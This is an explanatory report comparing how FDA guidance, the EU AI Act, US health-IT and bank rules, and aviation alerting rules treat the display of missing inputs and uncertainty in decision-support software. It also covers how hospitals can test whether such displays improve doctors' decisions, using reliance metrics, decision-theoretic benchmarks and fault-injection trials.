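How the FDA treats a product can depend on how far ahead it predicts. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency by Faruq and Deoras (2026), compares two versions of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for the version that predicts future risk in general, but it still oversees the version that predicts events in the next 24 hours.

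The boundary between these cases is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical". A developer whose model predicts deterioration within a week can't tell from the examples whether that prediction is time critical.

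Lack of time is a good reason for the FDA to review urgent software before it goes on sale, but it doesn't justify showing doctors less information. A doctor can't study how a model was trained while a patient is getting worse, but can read "lactate pending" in a second. Yet the recommendation to show missing inputs in the output is part of the test that urgent software fails.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

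The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, the source of the earlier quality-filter example, covers AI software that does count as a device. It is for manufacturers applying to sell such devices. It is not binding and had not been finalised by October 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. It was in the second tier of an earlier FDA list.

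The draft's section on labelling recommends that manufacturers explain how losing inputs would affect performance if the loss could prevent the device from producing an output. Read literally, this leaves out the woman's case, because the software produced an output despite her missing lactate. A manufacturer might still have to mention the problem under another recommendation, to describe all known limitations.

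The FDA's example of a limitation is a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis. But the recommendation concerns the labelling, and a doctor who read the manual six months ago may not remember the limitation when the model suggests the rare diagnosis.

The FDA's draft also recommends communicating information when the user needs it, for example through displays, reports or alarms. Manufacturers should consider where people will use the device, what else they will be doing and how soon they will have to act. If a hospital can change the device's operating point, such as the risk level at which it raises an alert, the labelling should explain how users can tell which setting is active.

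The labelling should also give confidence intervals for measures of accuracy. These intervals describe uncertainty about the model's average performance, not about its prediction for one patient. If a manual reported that the model detects 85% of deteriorating patients, with an interval of 82% to 88%, the doctor would still not know whether this woman's prediction of 15% was based on a complete record.

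The draft could influence displays even though it isn't binding. Manufacturers must submit their labelling, and existing regulations require directions that allow a professional to use the device safely. The FDA also recommends submitting pictures of the interface and sample reports that cover a range of expected results. A reviewer could use these to ask what the screen shows when a lactate result is missing.

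The FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a group of intended patients, may not adequately control it. This supports withholding the score for transplant patients rather than adding a warning to the manual.

The FDA may eventually issue guidance specific to medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026, but the paper sets no regulatory expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

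### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers more than medicine. The uses it classes as high-risk include scoring people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. Most duties on design and information fall on providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them. A bank or hospital that uses such a system is a deployer.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups and specify the input data. A bank could learn from the instructions that a credit model is less accurate for people with short credit histories,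 but a loan officer would still have to recognise that a particular applicant has a short history.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

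Neither article lists missing inputs or disagreement among models as things to display with each prediction. For a system that fills in missing values, though, Article 14 seems better read as requiring the interface to show when it has done so. Nobody can interpret "15%" correctly without knowing that the software filled in one of the inputs, and a manual written before the patient arrived cannot contain that fact. The text leaves room for dispute, and a provider could argue that good instructions and training are enough.

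These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. A hospital's deterioration score could fall into either group, depending on whether it counts as a triage system or as part of a regulated product.

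### Health records and bank models

A US health-IT rule published in January 2024 applies only to developers who seek certification for patient-record software with decision support. These developers must let users see "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, inputs, uses to avoid, validation results and plans for updates.

Source attributes would show the doctor that the model uses lactate, but not that this patient's lactate value is missing. Like a manual's contents, they are the same for every patient, although they are easier to reach from the record. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement, so developers and hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it.

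In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued supervisory guidance to US banks on model risk. It was not law, and it covered many kinds of models, from credit scores to loss forecasts. Most of it concerned how banks develop, validate and control their models. Under the guidance, reports for decision-makers should also be clear to people who don't build models, and a range of estimates under different inputs and assumptions can help show how accurate and stable a model is.

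This is close to showing "8% if her lactate is normal, 43% if high". But the regulators did not prescribe what a loan officer should see for each applicant. Banks also need to check which guidance their supervisors now apply.

### Flight-crew alerts

Aviation regulators have gone much further in specifying how a machine should warn people. The US rule on flight-crew alerting, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, binds manufacturers seeking certification for large passenger aircraft. It requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what, if anything, to do.

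The rule sorts alerts by how soon the crew must respond:

| Alert | Crew response | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate action | Red |
| Caution | Immediate awareness and later action | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Awareness, and possibly later action | Any colour except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Every alert must be understandable even when several appear at once, and must disappear when the condition that triggered it ends. Manufacturers must design the system to minimise false and nuisance alerts.

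The colours stand for urgency, not for the probability that something is wrong. A hospital that copied only the red and amber lights, and used them for levels of model confidence, would miss the most useful part of the rule, because a doctor needs to know what has happened and how soon to respond. Someone also has to check that the message appears in every version of the product, as the missing alert on the 737 MAX showed.

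The comparison with cockpit alerts has limits. Many of these alerts report a condition that engineers can define and test, such as low oil pressure. An alert about a missing laboratory result is similar, but an alert from a statistical detector that a patient is "unusual" is much less certain. Pilots also train on a particular type of aircraft, while a doctor may use several vendors' software in one shift with little training on any of it.

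### Disclosure in the manual and on the screen

The table compares the provisions described above. "On the screen" means that the information accompanies a particular prediction or event.

| Text | Legal force | Who it covers | Signals it reaches | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance, 2026 | Non-binding interpretation of a binding law | Developers of decision-support software for health professionals | Missing and unexpected inputs; unfamiliar groups, through a description of the data | Recommended for missing and unexpected inputs |
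| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Non-binding draft | Manufacturers applying to sell AI devices | Average accuracy; some lost inputs; known limitations | Recommended in general terms, when users need the information |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy and what affects it; input requirements; anomalies | Arguably needed for interpretation, but no list of signals |
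| US health-IT rule, 2024 | Binding for certification; removal proposed in 2025 | Developers of certified record software | Validation results, inputs and unsuitable uses | No signals for individual patients |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Supervisory guidance | Banks that use models | Uncertainty and limitations | Ranges suggested for reports, not for each applicant |
| US flight-crew alerting rule | Binding | Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft | Abnormal conditions, not the four signals as such | Required when the condition occurs |

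Only the aviation rule specifically requires a message at the moment a problem occurs. For machine predictions, the FDA's decision-support guidance comes closest, but it is a recommendation and doesn't cover urgent decisions. None of the provisions requires a developer to show that several models gave different answers for the same person, so no specific rule on disagreement stops a vendor from displaying only the average of five conflicting predictions.

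### How much of the display to prescribe

The FDA leaves the format open because the information people need depends on the device, its risks and its users. A nurse who photographs eyes in a busy clinic can't use the same screen as a transplant specialist planning treatment. The experiments described earlier found no reliable advantage for needles, dots or distributions, so regulators also have little basis for choosing a format. If a regulator required a confidence score on every screen, vendors would supply numbers that mean different things. The FDA also warns that explanations and visualisations can mislead users if developers don't design and test them well.

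The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, and its letter is about generative AI in general, so it is weak evidence against showing a short message about a missing test.

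One argument for minimum requirements is that buyers can't always tell from the screen whether results are missing. Suppose one vendor's screen lists missing results and another's doesn't. The second looks cleaner and may sell better, although its predictions rest on data with just as many gaps. A hospital that uses both may assume that nothing is missing when the second screen lists no gaps. A manual doesn't solve this problem, because only the running software can report which values it filled in for a particular patient.

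These arguments are compatible if regulators prescribe the content and leave the design to developers. A sensible minimum would cover facts the software already has or can easily check. The software should show when a missing, expired or filled-in input could change the decision, and when a patient belongs to a group the developers excluded. It should distinguish "no problem found" from "not checked". A vendor that displays a number called "confidence" should have to define it and report how well it has matched outcomes.

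Regulators should be more careful with statistical detectors. If every flag had to interrupt the doctor, false alarms could far outnumber real ones, as in the earlier example. Regulators should also avoid a universal rule on disagreement among models, which doesn't always predict errors and which the doctor can't always resolve. For both signals, they could require vendors to keep the separate outputs and test results, but let hospitals decide what their staff see.

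Such rules would also be easy to enforce. An inspector could delete the lactate result from a test patient's record, run the software and check what the screen shows.

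## Testing whether the interface improves decisions

An inspector can delete a lactate result to test whether the screen reports the gap, but this doesn't show whether doctors then make better decisions. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance similarly covers validating a device's performance and evaluating its usability in separate appendices. A hospital needs both kinds of test because a warning that works as intended can still do harm.

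### Why trust and agreement are poor measures

The easiest test is to ask doctors how much they trust the system or how confident they feel, but these ratings can rise even when performance doesn't improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants got 37.0% right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%), but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Higher trust isn't always better either, because a doctor who trusts a poor model more will usually make worse decisions.

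Another common measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the advice. It doesn't separate accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice. Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and people agree with it in 84. If they accept all the right advice and 4 pieces of wrong advice, 96% of their decisions are correct. If they accept all 20 pieces of wrong advice and 64 pieces of right advice, only 64% are correct. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer has the same weakness.

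### Four outcomes

To measure appropriate reliance, testers need to know whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. In a hypothetical trial, people judge 100 yes/no cases, and the advice is wrong in 20.

| Outcome | Decision | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | Correct | 72 | 60 |
| Overrode right advice | Wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Overrode wrong advice | Correct | 8 | 14 |
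| Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Total correct | | 80 | 74 |

With the warning, people catch 6 more errors, which halves overreliance, but they also reject 12 more pieces of correct advice. Their accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 74%. A vendor who reported only the drop in overreliance could still call the trial a success.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. Suppose all the wrong advice was to observe patients who later deteriorated, and all the right advice that people overrode was to observe patients who stayed well. If a miss counts as 4 units of harm and a needless intervention as 1, total harm falls from 56 units without the warning to 44 with it. If instead all the wrong advice was to intervene when patients didn't need it, and all the overridden advice was to intervene when they did, total harm would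 rise from 44 units to 86. Hullman and colleagues criticise accuracy for the same reason.

Some researchers also record what people would have decided without the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance while accounting for whether the advice was right. Ten used a measure called relative AI reliance, which is how often people switched their answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their original answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which show little about the effect of the advice. But they require people to answer before they see the advice, which few doctors do in practice and which may itself change how they use the advice.

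When a question has more than two possible answers, someone can reject wrong advice and still answer wrongly. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a recovery only when people rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer. Among people who saw explanations written by a language model, recovery was 16% on the visual puzzles and 48% on logic questions from a law-school admission test. Both groups accepted more than 80% of the right advice. Each group had only 20 people, but the gap in recovery is a reason to test a display on the task the hospital will use it for.

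### The best possible use of the same display

The fall to 74% doesn't show whether the warning was useless or people used it badly. Suppose the warning appeared in 20 of 100 cases, and the advice was wrong in 14 of those 20. Someone who overrode the advice only when the warning appeared would be right 88% of the time. If the people in the trial also overrode it in 14 cases where there was no warning and the advice was right, they would be right 74% of the time because they used a useful warning badly.

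Now suppose the warning appeared in 30 cases, and the advice was wrong in 12 of them. The advice was still right in the other 18, so someone with no other evidence should have followed it every time and would have been right in 80% of all cases. If people overrode the advice in all 30 cases and in 4 others, they could have caught the same 14 errors and rejected the same 20 pieces of correct advice as before. But this time, training people to respond to the warning would not help, and the hospital needs a better detector.

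The decision-theoretic benchmark is the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information on a display. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with someone who must decide each night whether to salt a car park. Ice on an unsalted car park costs 100 units and unnecessary salting costs 10, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 10/110, or about 9%. The forecast low is always 5 °C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

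- Without the display, the best policy is never to salt, because the average chance of frost is about 8%. This costs 7.96 units a night.
- With a display of the uncertainty, the best policy is to salt on the two riskier kinds of night. This costs 5.69 units, which is the benchmark.
- The difference of 2.27 units is the most that the display can save.

A display that showed only "5 °C" could save nothing, however clear its design. Researchers can also use the calculation to spot a badly designed experiment before anyone takes part. Under one payment scheme that Wu and colleagues consider, an ideal participant would earn 92.0 cents a night without looking at the display and 94.3 cents with it. Participants would have little reason to look, so a poor result would be weak evidence against the display.

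Researchers can also use the benchmark to find out why people fall short of it. In the earlier example, 100 patients had an average risk of 15%, and a mark separated 80 patients at 10% from 20 at 35%. An ideal doctor could use the mark to reduce the harm from 60 units to 45. If real doctors see the mark but still keep everyone under observation, the harm stays at 60. Doctors who estimate every patient's risk at 15% have learned nothing from the mark, which Wu and colleagues call belief loss. Doctors who estimate 12% for unmarked patients and 18% for marked ones have noticed the difference but underestimated it, which is optimization loss. A more prominent mark might help the first group, while the second needs to see "35%" beside the 20% threshold. Both groups make the same decisions, so a trial should also ask for risk estimates to tell them apart.

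*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the benchmark to separate two problems with advice: following it too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. In the invented trial where the warning appeared in 20 cases, people overrode the advice 34 times. If they had used the warning as well as possible while still overriding 34 times, they would have been right in about 76% of cases. They were right in 74%, and the ideal was 88%. Overriding too often therefore accounts for about 12 of the 14 points they lost, and overriding in the wrong cases for about 2.

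Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, also on law-school admission questions. People followed the AI too often, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations failed to help, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to be more careful would probably not have helped much. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal participant could hardly have improved on it. Guo and colleagues had to approximate the benchmark because each review or question was unique, but their conclusions held when they used a more cautious method.

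A hospital can make a similar calculation from past records before it builds a display. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a signal as the most it could improve the decisions people already make. If a "lactate pending" flag would have barely improved doctors' past decisions, they probably already knew the result was missing. The same reasoning applies to the model. Amin and colleagues point out that a better score on a standard test shows that a model's output is worth more on its own, but what matters is its value combined with what the doctor knows.

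### What 106 experiments found

Many experiments make a simpler comparison between people with AI, people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's AI systems existed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The deficit was 0.27 in tasks that required choosing among fixed options.

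The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, the AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For a hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor, the comparison with doctors alone matters most. The comparison with the AI alone shows how much accuracy the hospital may lose by involving the doctor.

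Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give the subject less attention. Their result is a good reason not to expect much from adding a confidence score. But they averaged over many different tasks and did not separate well-calibrated scores from poorly calibrated ones. They also did not separately analyse notices about missing tests or unfamiliar patients.

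*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 papers included groups that received this feedback. With feedback, people working with the AI scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than the better of the human or AI alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 lower, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's output, with scores 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without.

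None of these studies assigned feedback at random, so the feedback may not have caused the difference. Still, a trial should give people only the feedback they would get at work.

### What online experiments cannot show

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 recruited novices, and 7 used a simulated AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, so results from lay people may also hold for professionals. But unlike doctors, lay participants can't examine a patient or call a colleague. A short online session also can't show whether doctors will still read a warning after six months, or whether their patients do better.

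Many online experiments also make wrong advice much more common than it would be in a useful product. The advice was wrong in 40% of cases in two of Cohen and colleagues' experiments and in half the cases in the earlier experiment on shading uncertain words. The table shows how the results of the invented trial would change with the share of wrong advice if people still overrode right and wrong advice at the same rates.

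| Share of advice that is wrong | Correct without the warning | Correct with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% |
| 5% | 88% | 75% |

The warning improves accuracy only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. An experiment in which 40% of the advice was wrong would therefore show a benefit, even though the same warning would do considerable harm in a hospital where 5% was wrong.

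Online experiments can still rule out displays that people misread, without taking up doctors' time. If most lay participants take "85% complete" to mean "85% likely to be right", the hospital should change the wording before testing the display with doctors.

### Breaking the system on purpose

Engineers test equipment by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. A hospital can do this in a copy of its system, where doctors make decisions about invented patients as they would on a shift. The table gives four tests for the emergency department.

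| Fault | How to cause it | What the screen should show | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input removed | Delete the lactate result but keep the order | "Lactate pending", with the risk for each possible result | Get the result before deciding on a monitored bed |
| OOD case | Add a heart transplant to the patient's diagnoses | No risk estimate, and advice to call the transplant team | Assess the patient and make the call |
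| Models in conflict | Replace the five outputs with 5, 5, 5, 5 and 55% | The conflict and the finding behind it | Look for the cause of the fast pulse |
| Warning link broken | Disconnect the program that sends warnings to the screen | "Reliability checks not run" | Check the record, without assuming that all is well |

Testers should record what the screen showed separately from what the doctor decided. If the message appears but the doctor doesn't wait for the lactate, the wording or timing may be at fault. If the message is missing but the doctor waits anyway, the software has still failed, because the next doctor may not wait. In Allegheny County, child welfare workers partly made up for scores distorted by false zeros, so a test of their decisions alone could have missed the fault.

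Each faulty case needs a matching case without the fault. Otherwise, a display that made doctors suspicious of every prediction would pass the test. The tests should also include a case with a harmless gap in the patient's data, such as a missing weight, to check that the software doesn't interrupt doctors unnecessarily.

Some versions of each fault should be hard to detect. For example, the testers could replace the number of earlier admissions with a false 0, or mention the transplant only in a scanned letter. They should also repeat the tests on every version of the software in use, to catch faults like the missing alert on the 737 MAX.

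### From a silent trial to live use

Fault tests show how the system handles problems that the testers thought of. To learn how often problems occur, the hospital can run a silent trial, in which the software makes predictions for real patients but the staff treating them don't see the output. This shows how many warnings each shift would get, how many would be correct and whether the probabilities match outcomes. It can't show how doctors would respond, but the hospital can use the measured error rate to make a simulation with its own doctors more realistic.

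A simulation with a realistic error rate needs many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of wrong advice that doctors override, each group needs about 40 decisions on wrong advice, even if each comes from a different doctor. If 5% of the advice is wrong, each group needs about 800 cases. The testers could include more errors and then adjust the results to the real rate. But doctors who see many errors may become unusually suspicious, so a smaller group should also work at the real rate.

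The simulation should reproduce the time pressure of a shift, with several patients at once and the usual interruptions. The testers should add up the harm to all the patients, because a doctor who spends three minutes on a warning about one patient may keep a sicker patient waiting.

If the simulation goes well, the hospital can assign the old and new displays to doctors at random and compare what happens to their patients. Live outcomes are harder to interpret than simulated ones because when a patient stays well in a monitored bed, nobody can tell whether the bed was unnecessary or the care prevented a deterioration. The hospital should compare the total harm in the two groups instead of classifying every decision as right or wrong.

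Outcomes may also be missing for some people. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the share of investigated calls that led to no services for the family fell from 63% before the Allegheny tool to 56% afterwards. The drop suggests that workers got better at choosing which calls to investigate, but it doesn't show how many children in need were among the calls they did not investigate.

The system must log what was on the screen when the doctor decided, not only that the software sent a warning, because the warning may have arrived too late or opened behind another window. Suppose the software sends 100 warnings and doctors act on 40. If the logs show that only 50 appeared before the doctor decided, including those 40, then doctors acted on 80% of the warnings they could have seen. Without the logs, the hospital might conclude that doctors ignore most warnings. With them, it can see that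 it should fix the delay before making the warnings more forceful.
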